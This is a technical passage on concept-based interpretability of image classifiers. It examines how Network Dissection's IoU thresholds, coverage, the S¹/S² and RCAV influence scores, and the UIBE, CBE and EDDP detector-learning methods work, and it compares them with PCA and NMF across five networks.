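Here Mᵢ(x) is the detector's mask for image x, L_c(x) is the region labelled with the concept, and the vertical bars count pixels. The formula sums over images before dividing, so a detection in an image without the concept also lowers the score. Some images have no labels of a given kind, such as texture labels. According to *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, a workshop paper on the same method, the sums account for this so that missing labels don't count as errors.

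The detector gets the name of the concept with the highest IoU. The best of 1,197 scores will be somewhat too high by chance, so, following Fong and Vedaldi, *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* chooses the name on one part of Broden and measures the IoU on another.

Suppose a detector marks 400 pixels, the concept's label covers 1,000, and 200 pixels are in both. The union has 400 + 1,000 − 200 = 1,200 pixels, so the IoU is 200/1,200, or 0.17. Precision, the share of detected pixels that have the label, is 200/400 = 0.5. Recall, the share of labelled pixels that the detector finds, is 200/1,000 = 0.2. The three are related by

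1/IoU = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1

which here gives 6 = 2 + 5 − 1. The F1 score, which Doumanoglou and colleagues also report, combines precision and recall into 2 × 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.29.

Bau and colleagues count a channel as a concept detector if its IoU exceeds 0.04, which is a low threshold. By the formula above, a detector with precision and recall of 7.7 per cent each has an IoU of 0.04, although more than nine in ten of its detections are wrong. A detector with perfect precision has the same IoU if it finds 4 per cent of the labelled pixels. Because the threshold doesn't distinguish a narrow but reliable detector from a poor one, it helps to report precision separately.

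High IoUs are rare, however. On their project page, Bau and colleagues show ten channels of a ResNet as detectors of houses, dogs, trains, plants and airplanes, with IoUs between 0.087 and 0.293. The scores are low partly because feature maps are coarse. If an object measures 16 × 16 pixels and the detector marks the whole 32 × 32 cell around it, the IoU is only 0.25 even though the detector chose the right cell. Bau and colleagues report that a different cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the qualitative conclusions. The cut-off is therefore better suited to comparing layers or networks than to confirming that an individual name is right.

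A component's name can be wrong even when its IoU is respectable. In the eye and wheel example, a threshold of 0 on the second PCA component, (3, 2, 3), selects the strong eye and the strong wheel. This selection shares one patch with the two eye patches, and their union has three, so the IoU for "eye" is 0.33. The IoU for "wheel" is the same, so the component's name depends on how the program breaks ties.

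### How the threshold changes the scores

A quantile threshold makes every detector mark the same share of the pixels, however common its concept is. If that share differs from the concept's own share, the IoU must stay below 1. It is at most the smaller share divided by the larger, because the overlap fits within the smaller region and the union contains the larger one. The table gives this limit, assuming all images count towards the score.

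| Concept's share of pixels | Top 0.5% | Top 2% | Top 5% | Top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

If a detector fires on the usual 0.5 per cent of patches, even a perfect ranking of patches by "sky" would have an IoU of only 0.10 when sky covers 5 per cent of the pixels. If it fires on 2 per cent, a perfect ranking for an object that covers 0.05 per cent of the pixels could not reach the IoU of 0.04 needed to name the component. A learned threshold avoids this problem because each detector can fire as often as its concept occurs.

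*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) sets the threshold at the top 0.5 per cent, like Bau and colleagues, whereas *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (2019) sets it at the top 5 per cent. So IoUs from the two papers are not comparable, even for the same network.

Doumanoglou and colleagues say they set the threshold at the top 0.5 per cent for NMF and for single channels, but at the top 20 per cent for PCA in the same comparison, a value they attribute to Graziani and colleagues. The PCA figure is probably a misprint. If each of the 448 PCA detectors fired on 20 per cent of the patches, about 90 would fire on the average patch. The paper reports 8.89, which fits a threshold of about 2 per cent. Even at 2 per cent, the PCA detectors fire about four times as often as the NMF detectors, so differences in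 precision or IoU may come partly from the thresholds.

Average precision does not require a threshold. It ranks all patches by score and averages the precision at each level of recall. Only the component's name still depends on a threshold, because Network Dissection assigns it by IoU. Average precision is therefore safer than precision or IoU alone for comparing PCA with NMF.

### Missing labels and repeated names

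Network Dissection can only assign names that exist in the annotated collection. *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating textual explanations of neurons, also points out this limitation. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a channel can match a concept people understand and still score poorly because Broden lacks it. For example, a component that responds perfectly to watermarks will score badly if no one has labelled watermarks, and it may get the name of something that often appears near them. A low IoU is therefore weak evidence that a component is meaningless, particularly for a network trained on images unlike Broden's.

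Some components fit a combination of labels better than any single one. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* mentions a later procedure by Mu and Andreas that names channels with logical expressions such as "blue AND (NOT water)". This allows more names, but every term still has to be in the collection.

The opposite problem is that several detectors can share a name. For ResNet-18, Doumanoglou and colleagues found that 339 of 384 NMF components passed the 0.04 cut-off, but these had only 175 different names. One possible cause is a coarse label, such as "sky" for both clear and cloudy skies. Another is that the factorisation may have split one concept into redundant parts. The basis-extraction paper describes repeated names as a possible strength, because a concept may lie along more than one direction, but also as a limitation, because they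 leave fewer directions for other concepts. To tell which cause applies, an analyst has to compare the patches that each detector marks.

### Scoring a whole set of detectors

Doumanoglou and colleagues report two statistics that need no labels, coverage and redundancy. Coverage is the share of patches on which at least one detector fires, and redundancy is the average number of detectors that fire per patch, across all patches. High coverage and low redundancy are desirable because a patch usually shows a few concepts and rarely shows none.

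With quantile thresholds, redundancy equals the number of detectors times the share of patches on which each one fires, so 448 detectors at 0.5 per cent have a redundancy of about 2.2 whatever they detect. Computing the threshold on different images or after enlarging the maps can change this value slightly. Coverage is more informative about the components because it depends on how much the detectors overlap. If these 448 detectors fired independently, they would cover 1 − 0.995⁴⁴⁸, or 89 per cent, of the patches. Lower coverage indicates that they tend to fire on the same patches. But coverage is easy to inflate, because a single detector that fires on every patch raises it to 100 per cent while adding at most 1 to the redundancy.

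Two other scores, S¹ and S², summarise how well the detectors match their names. Let φᵢ be the IoU of detector i for its assigned name, measured on the validation images, and let ξ be a cut-off between 0 and 1. S¹ counts the detectors with φᵢ ≥ ξ and integrates this count over all cut-offs:

S¹ = ∫₀¹ (number of detectors with φᵢ ≥ ξ) dξ

A detector with an IoU of 0.2 is counted at every cut-off from 0 to 0.2 and at none above, so it adds exactly 0.2 to the integral. The same applies to every detector, and therefore

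S¹ = φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_I = I × (mean IoU)

where I is the number of detectors. S² counts names instead of detectors. At each cut-off it includes a name if at least one detector with that name reaches the cut-off. A name therefore stays in the count until the cut-off exceeds the IoU of its best detector, which gives

S² = Σ_c (highest φᵢ among detectors named c)

For example, suppose three detectors named "sky" have IoUs of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, and one named "wheel" has 0.05. Then S¹ is 0.50 and S² is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. Adding a fourth sky detector with an IoU of 0.18 raises S¹ to 0.68 but leaves S² unchanged. If every detector has a different name, the two scores are equal. The basis-extraction paper reports equal scores for a supervised method that learns one direction for each labelled concept.

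The basis-extraction paper does not divide S¹ by the number of detectors, so that sets of different sizes can be compared in absolute terms. This means 1,000 detectors with an IoU of 0.01 get the same S¹ as 50 detectors with an IoU of 0.20. Neither score applies the 0.04 cut-off, so detectors that would not normally get a name still add to the total. Using both ends of each PCA component would also double the number of detectors and raise S¹, even if the added detectors were mediocre. S¹ is therefore only meaningful for comparing sets of equal size. S² is a better measure of how many concepts a set covers, but many weak matches can also raise it.

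Without using Broden's labels, Doumanoglou and colleagues measure whether each detector responds to a single kind of thing. They use CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. For each detector, they take 100 images from its most confident detections, crop a rectangle around the detected region in each, and convert the crops into CLIP vectors. They average the distance between vectors over all pairs of crops, then average the results over the detectors. A lower value means that crops from the same detector are more alike on average, as measured by CLIP.

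This measure can give a high score to a component whose concept is missing from Broden, but it depends on which images CLIP places close together. Red cars, red flowers and red curtains probably lie far apart in CLIP's space, so a perfect detector for red could score worse than a rough one for dogs. The measure also uses only the strongest detections.

Doumanoglou and colleagues argue that agreement with Broden's labels is an implicit human evaluation, because the labels come from human annotators. They did not run a study with people. Their argument is reasonable for the categories in Broden, except the colour names, which were assigned automatically. But agreement with the labels doesn't test whether someone who sees a component's patches would recognise what they have in common, which is closer to what Zhang and colleagues asked their participants.

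### Measuring influence with RCAV

None of these scores shows whether the classifier uses what a detector finds. To measure this, Doumanoglou and colleagues use RCAV, a test that Pfau and colleagues introduced in 2020. It adds a fixed multiple of a concept's direction v to the embedding at every position,

xₚ → xₚ + αv

and records how the probability of a class k changes. Doumanoglou and colleagues set α to 5. Over a set of images, each pair of direction and class gets a sensitivity score between −1 and 1. A score of 1 means that the step consistently favours the class, −1 that it consistently counts against it, and 0 that the effect is inconsistent.

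The original test moved activations along the detector's decoding direction. Doumanoglou and colleagues use the encoding direction instead, following a later proposal by Pahde and colleagues. In the eye and wheel example, a step along the eye's decoding direction, (10, 3, −1)/33, would lower the third channel, which only wheels affect. Any effect on the prediction could come from weakening the wheel signal rather than adding an eye.

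The test was tried on a small network that classifies chess pieces. In its training data, half of the rook images had the word "rook" written in a corner. A step along the direction found for this watermark scored 1 for rook and −1 for bishop and knight, as expected if the network relies on the watermark.

The influence score I¹ is the average absolute sensitivity over all directions and classes:

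I¹ = average of |Sᵢₖ| over all i and k

where Sᵢₖ is the sensitivity of class k to direction i. The sensitivity appears to count how often the probability rises or falls and to ignore by how much. On networks with 1,000 classes, Doumanoglou and colleagues report averages above 0.9. The absolute changes in 1,000 probabilities can add up to at most 2 in any image, so an average based on the size of the changes could not exceed 0.002.

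If I¹ counts only the sign of each change, a high value is easy to obtain. Suppose a wheel direction raises the scores of 20 vehicle classes equally and leaves the other 980 unchanged. The probabilities must sum to 1, so each of the 980 loses a little in every image. The 20 classes then have a sensitivity of 1 and the other 980 have −1, so the average absolute sensitivity is 1, the maximum. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that interpretable directions may have a lower I¹ because they affect fewer classes, but a direction that raises only a few classes' scores can also reach the maximum.

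Even a random direction can score highly. When only average pooling and a linear layer follow, the step adds α(gₖ · v) to the score of class k in every image, where gₖ is the weight vector of the class. Its probability pₖ rises if and only if

exp(α gₖ · v) > Σⱼ pⱼ exp(α gⱼ · v)

The right-hand side is a weighted average over all classes, so the class with the largest gₖ · v gains in every image and the class with the smallest loses in every image, whatever v represents. A large step also makes the remaining classes more likely to gain in every image or lose in every image.

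RCAV addresses this with a significance test, which I¹ lacks. For each detector, Doumanoglou and colleagues shuffle the labels marking which patches contain the concept, train a classifier on the shuffled labels and estimate a direction from it. They repeat this 100 times and check whether the real direction affects a class more than the random ones do. To correct for multiple comparisons, they divide the significance level of 0.05 by the number of detectors and the number of classes, which gives about 3 × 10⁻⁷ for 448 detectors and the 365 classes of Places365. Ranking a direction against 100 random ones cannot establish a probability that small, so the test would have to assume a shape for the distribution of the random scores. A simpler check is to compute I¹ for random directions too and report how far the components' scores exceed theirs.

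## How binary concept detectors are learned

The learned detectors that earlier sections compared with PCA and NMF come from three papers. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (UIBE; Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas, 2023) introduced the basic method. *Concept Basis Extraction for Latent Space Interpretation of Image Classifiers* (CBE; Doumanoglou, Zarpalas and Driessens, 2024) extends it and also uses the classifier's output. Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs (EDDP; Doumanoglou and colleagues, 2025) relaxes some of the constraints and gives each concept a separate encoding direction. All three methods leave the classifier's weights unchanged and train the detectors without concept or class labels.

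### Few detectors per patch

A detector with output y = σ(w · x − t) fires on a patch when y exceeds 0.5. If a network has reliable detectors for "car", "plane", "sky", "red" and "white", only "car" and "red" fire on a patch from a red car. UIBE therefore searches for directions w and thresholds t that make few detectors fire on each patch.

Good concept detectors have this property, but so do any detectors that use linear boundaries to divide the patches into groups with little overlap, even if those groups don't match concepts.

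UIBE requires the directions to be perpendicular unit vectors. Training starts from the natural basis, and in the experiments there were as many detectors as channels, so the result is a rotation of the layer's own axes. Because a unit vector cannot control how sharply the output rises, UIBE adds a width M:

y = σ((w · x − t) / M)

It also rescales each projection w · x to mean zero and variance one across the patches, so that all detectors can share one t and one M. In the original units, each learned threshold therefore lies the same number of standard deviations above the mean of its projection. Detectors can still fire on different shares of the patches, because the distributions of their projections differ in shape.

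### The four losses of UIBE

Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses. The sparsity loss expresses the main idea. For each patch, UIBE divides the detectors' outputs by their sum, qᵢ = yᵢ / Σⱼ yⱼ, and computes the entropy

−Σᵢ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

which it averages over all patches. The entropy is 0 if one detector accounts for the whole sum, and log₂ k if k detectors contribute equally.

Dividing by the sum discards the overall size of the outputs, so a patch on which no detector fires can still have low entropy. The maximum activation loss corrects this by using the original outputs inside the logarithm:

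−Σᵢ qᵢ log₂ yᵢ

Since yᵢ = qᵢ Σⱼ yⱼ, this equals the entropy minus the logarithm of the summed outputs. The table shows both losses for four detectors on four different patches.

| Outputs of the four detectors | Sparsity loss | Maximum activation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.97, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.08 | 0.11 |
| 0.97, 0.97, 0.97, 0.97 | 2.00 | 0.04 |
| 0.097, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.24 | 3.56 |

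Neither loss alone is enough to identify the patch with a single confident detector. The entropy is the same for the top and bottom rows, although no detector fires in the bottom row, and the maximum activation loss is lowest when all four detectors fire. UIBE weights the sparsity loss by 2 and the maximum activation loss by 5, which gives totals of 1.7, 2.7, 4.2 and 18.3. The patch with a single confident detector has the lowest total.

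Shrinking M is an easy way to push outputs towards 0 or 1. The output rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over a distance of about 4.4M, so with a tiny M almost every patch gets an output near 0 or 1, wherever the boundary lies. The maximum margin loss, 1/M, penalizes a small M, so outputs near 0 or 1 then require a gap between the patches on either side of the boundary, as in a support vector machine.

The inactive classifier loss deals with detectors that never fire. Such detectors are useless, but they make sparsity easier to achieve. For each detector, the loss is

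(1/ν) max(0, ν − mean of y^γ)

where ν is the minimum share of patches on which the detector should fire. The exponent γ, which UIBE sets to 2.5, reduces the weight of undecided outputs: an output of 0.5 counts as only 0.18. UIBE can set different minimums for different groups of detectors, but CBE drops this option because it made little difference. In CBE, ν is a fixed proportion τ divided by the number of detectors. With τ = 0.9 and 512 detectors, each should fire on at least 0.18 per cent of the patches.

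### Adding the classifier's output

UIBE uses only the activations, so it can find tidy groups of patches that have no effect on the classifier's predictions. CBE adds a fifth loss to connect the concepts to the predictions. Suppose a classifier recognises a park by its people, trees and benches. Removing these concepts from the activations should leave it unable to recognise the scene.

For each patch, CBE computes the signed distance dᵢ = wᵢ · x − tᵢ to the boundary of every detector. Where a detector fires, CBE moves the embedding back by dᵢ along wᵢ, to the boundary. Where it does not fire, CBE leaves the embedding almost unchanged, with a sigmoid to make the transition gradual:

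x′ = x − Σᵢ σ(5dᵢ) dᵢ wᵢ

The rest of the network then computes class probabilities from the altered feature map, and training rewards high entropy in these probabilities. This doesn't require the correct class, because the loss treats all classes alike.

Doumanoglou and colleagues chose the weights for the sum of five losses with an automated search that scored each setting by S² on Broden's concept labels. The labels therefore influenced the settings, although they were not used to train the detectors. The search gave the new loss a weight of 0.25 for ResNet-18 but 0.05 for VGG16, the lowest value allowed. For ResNet-50, they reused the ResNet-18 settings without further tuning, which is closer to what an analyst without labels would have to do.

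### Are perpendicular directions justified?

UIBE and CBE, like PCA, require perpendicular directions, but for a different reason. Doumanoglou and colleagues argue that "car" and "red" are independent concepts, so a car should not register as red just because the two detectors' directions are close together. Many directions cannot all be far more than 90 degrees apart, so the detectors are kept perpendicular even for concepts that exclude one another, such as "car" and "tree", though a wider angle might suit those better. When the researchers spread more than 64 vectors as widely as possible in their 2023 paper, the vectors ended up nearly perpendicular. They acknowledge in the same paper that the constraint does not suit positively correlated concepts, such as "car" and "car door".

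As supporting evidence, the paper reports the angles between 660 directions fitted with concept labels on ResNet-18. The mean was 85.7 degrees, with a standard deviation of 3.8. Random directions in 512 dimensions would average 90 degrees with a standard deviation of about 2.5, so the mean provides little information about concepts. The smallest angle, 45.5 degrees, is more informative because it shows that at least one pair of labelled concepts had directions that cannot both belong to a perpendicular basis.

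The argument about cars and redness also relies on each concept having only one direction. Whether a red detector fires on a car depends on the angle between red's decoding direction and car's encoding direction. The angle between the two decoding directions does not determine this. In the eye and wheel example, the decoding directions (10, 3, −1)/33 and (−1, 3, 10)/33 are about 96 degrees apart, yet each responds only to its own concept.

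EDDP therefore removes the requirement and the rescaling of projections. Each detector has its own direction, threshold and width, which equals 1/‖w‖. To keep the grouping useful without the constraint, EDDP changes one loss and adds another. The focal sparsity loss replaces the plain average of the entropies with a weighted average. In the simplest setting, a patch on which k detectors fire has a weight of roughly 1 − 1/k, which is close to 0 for one detector, 0.5 for two and 0.75 for four, so training concentrates on patches with too many detections.

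The excessively active classifier loss is the counterpart of the penalty on inactive detectors. It applies when a detector's average output exceeds a maximum share ρ, and it weights the most overactive detectors most heavily. Without it, one detector could fire on nearly every patch, which would satisfy the sparsity criterion but be uninformative.

For ResNet-18, Doumanoglou and colleagues set the limits at 400 and 50,000 patches per detector. The upper limit is roughly 2 per cent of Broden's 3.1 million patches. If sky covers 5 per cent of the patches, a single detector that finds all of it will incur a penalty. To avoid the penalty, training has to leave some sky undetected or divide it among several detectors, which may be another reason that names repeat.

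### Estimating the encoding direction

EDDP assumes that each patch embedding is a sum of concepts, unrelated variation and a constant:

x = Σᵢ αᵢ sᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼ dⱼ + c

Here sᵢ is the encoding direction of concept i and αᵢ is its amount. The vectors dⱼ, called distractors, carry variation that has nothing to do with the concepts. If a detector's direction w is perpendicular to every distractor and to the encoding directions of all other concepts, its reading z = w · x rises and falls only with its own concept. The encoding direction then follows from a standard formula:

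ŝ = cov[x, z] / var[z]

This is each channel's regression slope, the average change in the channel when the reading rises by one. The constant c does not affect it. For the earlier two-channel embedding α(1, 0) + β(1, 1), the decoding direction (1, −1) gives z = α. If α and β are independent, the covariance of the embedding with z is (var[α], 0), and dividing by var[α] gives the encoding direction (1, 0).

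The formula goes wrong when concepts exclude one another. The eye coefficients of the four eye and wheel patches are 1, 2, 0 and 0, and the wheel coefficients are 0, 0, 1 and 2. Across all four patches, wheel falls by an average of 0.82 for each unit by which eye rises. The estimated encoding direction for "eye" is therefore

(3, 1, 0) − 0.82 × (0, 1, 3) = (3, 0.18, −2.45)

which is closer to the contrast between eye and wheel that PCA returned than to the eye itself. EDDP avoids this by using only patches on which the detector fires. Among the two eye patches, the amount of wheel is constant at zero, and the formula returns (3, 1, 0) exactly. It still assumes that, within the patches that show a concept, its amount is uncorrelated with the amounts of other concepts. That may fail for concepts that strengthen together, such as fur and ears.

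The filter–signal orthogonality loss helps each detector ignore other concepts. It is the root mean square of the cosines between each detector's direction and the estimated encoding directions of all other concepts. It ended at about 0.02 when training included it and often at about 0.1 when it was left out. Random directions in 512 dimensions would give about 0.04. EDDP has no similar loss for distractors because it never estimates them.

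In a synthetic test with three concepts, two distractors and eight channels, EDDP recovered the true encoding directions almost perfectly, even though they were not perpendicular and had negative entries. The data followed the assumed model exactly, so the result confirms that the procedure works when its assumptions hold. The true directions are unknown in real networks, so Doumanoglou and colleagues changed an image's pixels step by step to increase a detector's reading, and recorded how the patch embeddings moved. They did this for 100 randomly chosen detectors that passed the IoU cut-off, with ten images each. In about 90 per cent of cases, the direction of movement had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the estimated encoding direction. That is far above chance, but the two directions could still be up to about 45 degrees apart.

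### Aligning the two kinds of uncertainty

CBE's use of the classifier treats only detected concepts as evidence, but the absence of a concept can matter too. For example, a scene without water is less likely to be a beach. EDDP is therefore based on the assumption that the classifier should be uncertain when every detector's reading is exactly at its threshold. It moves each patch embedding to such a point, whether its readings start above or below the thresholds, and again rewards high entropy in the class probabilities. In the 2025 paper, this is called uncertainty region alignment.

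EDDP has two variants, which move the embeddings in different ways. EDDP-U, the unconstrained variant, moves an embedding to the nearest point where all detectors are undecided. If the columns of W are the detectors' directions and t is the list of thresholds, the step to subtract is

(Wᵀ)⁺(Wᵀx − t)

where ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse, a generalisation of the matrix inverse. EDDP-C, the constrained variant, allows movement only along the estimated encoding directions, the columns of Ŝ:

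Ŝ(WᵀŜ)⁺(Wᵀx − t)

In the two-channel example, the embedding (5, 2) contains 3 units of the concept and 2 of unrelated variation, and the detector has direction (1, −1) and threshold 1. EDDP-C moves the embedding along the encoding direction to (3, 2), which lowers the concept to 1 and leaves the unrelated variation at 2. EDDP-U moves it to the nearest point at the threshold, (4, 3), which also lowers the concept to 1 but raises the unrelated variation to 3. A change in the classifier's output after EDDP-U could come from either the concept or the unrelated variation.

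EDDP-C uses the filter–signal orthogonality loss and trains both sets of directions together. EDDP-U omits that loss and estimates the encoding directions after training the detectors.

When there are as many detectors as channels, and their directions are linearly independent, only one point lies exactly on every threshold. A full step would move every patch of every image to that point, so the classifier's output would be the same for every image. Doumanoglou and colleagues found that results improved when they moved each embedding a random 10 to 50 per cent of the way. This keeps the images distinct, but it weakens the stated rationale. After a step of 50 per cent, a reading 2 units above its threshold is still 1 unit above it, so training rewards uncertain predictions even while some detectors remain confident.

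### Training under constraints

The losses conflict. Confident outputs favour steep detectors, for example, while the margin loss favours gradual ones. UIBE and CBE balance them with fixed weights, which control the final value of each loss only indirectly. EDDP instead minimises two losses and sets upper limits for the others:

minimise 2.6 × (focal sparsity) + 0.25 × (uncertainty alignment)

subject to a limit on each remaining loss. The augmented Lagrangian method enforces the limits by adding a penalty for each violation and increasing it for as long as the violation lasts.

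The limit for the maximum activation loss is 0.8, so if a single detector accounted for the output on every patch, its typical output would have to be at least 2⁻⁰·⁸, or 0.57, just above the level at which it fires. The margin limit of 5 for ResNet-18 corresponds to a typical width of 0.2, so a detector's output rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over about 0.9 units of the projection. The losses for inactive and overactive detectors have limits of zero.

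Training proceeds in stages:

1. Learn perpendicular detectors as in CBE, but with EDDP-U's alignment loss in place of CBE's classifier loss.
2. Remove the perpendicularity constraint and the rescaling, add the focal sparsity and overactivity losses, and continue training.
3. Estimate the initial encoding directions from the patches on which each detector fires.
4. For EDDP-C, train both sets of directions together with the constrained alignment loss and the filter–signal orthogonality loss.

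### What detectors gain over PCA and NMF, and what they cost

Because detectors separate patches instead of rebuilding activations, they should work better than PCA and NMF for rare concepts, as long as the concept fills at least the minimum group size. In a collection the size of Broden, the class-specific concept from the earlier dilution example would fill about 310 patches, fewer than the 400 that EDDP requires on ResNet-18, so a detector for this concept alone would incur a penalty.

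Training also sets the thresholds, and EDDP's limits allow one detector to fire a hundred times as often as another. Both the directions and the activations may have negative entries, so the method suits networks with SiLU. Unlike plain PCA and NMF, it also uses the classifier's weights, although FACE showed that NMF can take predictions into account too.

EDDP requires many more choices than PCA or NMF. PCA needs a rank, and NMF needs a rank and a starting point. EDDP needs the number of detectors, minimum and maximum group sizes, two loss weights, several limits and exponents, and a learning rate and duration for each stage. The two loss weights, 2.6 and 0.25, come from CBE's label-based search for ResNet-18, so concept labels indirectly influence EDDP as well.

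Lowering the margin limit from 5 to 4 raised EDDP-U's S² from 16.5 to 23.0 on EfficientNet with 1,120 detectors, but made almost no difference on ResNet-18. Calculating S² requires concept labels, so an analyst without them could not use it to choose the better setting.

Training also takes longer than PCA, which needs only one pass over the activations. The three training stages of EDDP-C on ResNet-18 run for 500, 2,500 and 1,250 passes. The alignment loss adds computation because every step has to run the altered activations through the rest of the classifier. It is less clear whether training takes longer than NMF, which Doumanoglou and colleagues set to run for 100,000 iterations, but on feature maps reduced to 2 × 2 positions.

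Finally, none of the losses measures how well the detectors and their directions rebuild an embedding. EDDP's constrained step partly addresses this by expressing the difference between an embedding and its undecided point as a sum of encoding directions. But the directions don't explain the undecided point itself, and no loss keeps it small. To measure fidelity, an analyst would have to store the undecided point for every patch or fit a separate model to predict it.

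## PCA and NMF measured against learned detectors

The main comparison of plain PCA and NMF with learned detectors on pooled activations comes from the 2025 paper that introduced EDDP. Doumanoglou and colleagues analysed the last convolutional layer of five networks. ResNet-18 (512 channels) classifies scenes from Places365. VGG16 (512), EfficientNet-b0 (1,280) and Inception-v3 (2,048) classify images from ImageNet. ResNet-50 (2,048) recognises actions in short videos from Moments in Time.

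All methods used activations from Broden, except on ResNet-50, where they used an extended version of Broden with 23,000 more images and 210 added action labels. For each network, Doumanoglou and colleagues requested as many directions as there are channels, then seven eighths and three quarters of that number. They replaced NMF with the natural basis when the number of directions equaled the number of channels, and they left NMF out on EfficientNet.

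NMF components and single channels fire on their top 0.5 per cent of patches, and PCA components probably fire on about 2 per cent. EDDP instead learns its thresholds.

### Results on ResNet-18

The table gives results for 448 directions, with the natural basis of 512 directions for reference. EDDP-U and EDDP-C are the unconstrained and constrained variants.

| Measure | PCA | NMF | EDDP-U | EDDP-C | Channels (512) |
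|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Redundancy (lower is better) | 8.89 | 1.79 | 1.32 | 1.33 | 1.79 |
| Precision | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Recall | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| F1 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Average precision | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| CLIP distance (lower is better) | 7.48 | 6.96 | 6.64 | 6.72 | 7.02 |
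| S¹ | 18.1 | 31.8 | 47.5 | 46.3 | 34.6 |
| S² | 5.6 | 18.2 | 32.1 | 31.3 | 18.7 |
| Mean IoU | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Influence (I¹) | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

EDDP-U scores best on every measure except influence, and PCA is far behind on every measure that uses Broden's labels. Thresholds cannot explain PCA's low scores, because its average precision, which does not depend on them, is only 0.16, compared with 0.43 for NMF. The gap between NMF and EDDP-U is smaller and varies by measure, with almost equal F1 scores.

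NMF and EDDP-U also find a similar number of nameable concepts. Of the 448 NMF components, 372 pass the IoU cut-off of 0.04, compared with 364 EDDP-U detectors. The NMF components have 194 different names and the detectors 222, 14 per cent more. EDDP-U's S² is 77 per cent higher, so most of its advantage comes from overlapping the labelled regions better, with only a little from covering more concepts.

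More than half of these names are scenes (120 of NMF's 194 and 129 of EDDP-U's 222). ResNet-18 was trained to classify scenes, so many of the concepts at this layer may be close to the output classes. Names for parts of objects are rare, with 7 for NMF and 6 for EDDP-U. Of the 183 PCA components that pass the cut-off, 127 are texture detectors, and these share only 33 names.

The average number of detectors that fire on a patch where at least one fires (redundancy divided by coverage) is 11.9 for PCA, 3.5 for NMF and 1.5 for EDDP-U. Coverage and redundancy deserve less weight than the other measures, though, because EDDP's losses directly reward covering most patches with few detectors each, which PCA and NMF do not optimize for. A good result for EDDP on these two measures therefore shows that its training worked.

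The table's precision and recall scores must rest on different measurements from its IoU scores. If they shared the same measurements, each detector's IoU would equal F1 / (2 − F1), and because this curve bends upwards, the mean IoU of a set of detectors could not be lower than the value at its mean F1. A mean F1 of 0.32 would therefore imply a mean IoU of at least 0.19, but the table gives 0.11. For EDDP-U on EfficientNet, the implied minimum is 0.16 and the reported value is 0.03. Doumanoglou and colleagues describe precision and recall as scores for classifying patches and IoU as a score for segmentation, which coarse outlines lower considerably. A precision of 0.83 therefore does not mean that 83 per cent of the pixels in a detector's masks have the right label.

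### Where PCA and NMF keep up

The next table shows all five networks at seven eighths of the channel count. Each cell lists PCA, NMF and EDDP-U in that order.

| Network | Precision | Average precision | S¹ | S² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.25 / 0.67 / 0.83 | 0.16 / 0.43 / 0.53 | 18.1 / 31.8 / 47.5 | 5.6 / 18.2 / 32.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.16 / 0.57 / 0.78 | 0.10 / 0.30 / 0.40 | 65.8 / 77.0 / 162.9 | 3.6 / 19.0 / 34.2 |
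| Inception-v3 | 0.28 / 0.60 / 0.86 | 0.17 / 0.32 / 0.58 | 59.2 / 72.9 / 210.4 | 4.1 / 15.9 / 25.8 |
| VGG16 | 0.28 / 0.62 / 0.59 | 0.16 / 0.31 / 0.30 | 25.8 / 24.8 / 34.7 | 3.1 / 9.9 / 10.3 |
| EfficientNet | 0.28 / – / 0.76 | 0.19 / – / 0.39 | 42.3 / – / 31.4 | 2.7 / – / 16.5 |

On VGG16, NMF matches the learned detectors in precision and average precision, and with 384 directions it has the highest S², 9.7 against 9.4 for EDDP-U. EDDP-U still has the better S¹ and CLIP distance (6.93 against 7.44). The patches that each EDDP-U detector selects are therefore more similar as measured by CLIP, but they agree no better with Broden's labels.

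This is not an isolated result for VGG16. In their 2024 paper, Doumanoglou and colleagues compared the single channels with UIBE and CBE, the two earlier detector methods, on a VGG16 with batch normalisation:

| Network | S¹: channels / UIBE / CBE | S²: channels / UIBE / CBE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 35.5 / 60.9 / 69.4 | 18.3 / 28.4 / 31.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 90.8 / 124.7 / 131.7 | 16.2 / 18.5 / 26.9 |
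| VGG16 | 34.7 / 47.6 / 49.0 | 11.9 / 11.7 / 12.1 |

None of the three detector methods has raised S² on VGG16 much above the channels' score. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that training puts less pressure on VGG16 to separate concepts linearly in its last feature map. VGG16 passes that map through several fully connected layers with nonlinear steps between them, whereas the other four networks average the map and apply one linear layer.

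On EfficientNet, PCA has a higher S¹ than EDDP-U at all three ranks. With 1,120 detectors, the mean IoU is 0.038 for PCA and 0.028 for EDDP-U, both below the cut-off for naming a detector. PCA scores higher because it has many weak matches to a few labels, as its S² of 2.7 shows.

How often the detectors fire probably contributes. The average PCA detector fires on 2.2 per cent of patches and the average EDDP-U detector on 0.14 per cent (redundancy divided by the number of detectors). If a concept covers 5 per cent of the pixels, a detector that fires on 0.14 per cent cannot have an IoU above 0.03. EDDP aims for about one detector to fire per patch however many detectors there are, so each detector fires on a smaller share of patches as their number grows. An analyst looking for large, common things such as sky should therefore request fewer detectors.

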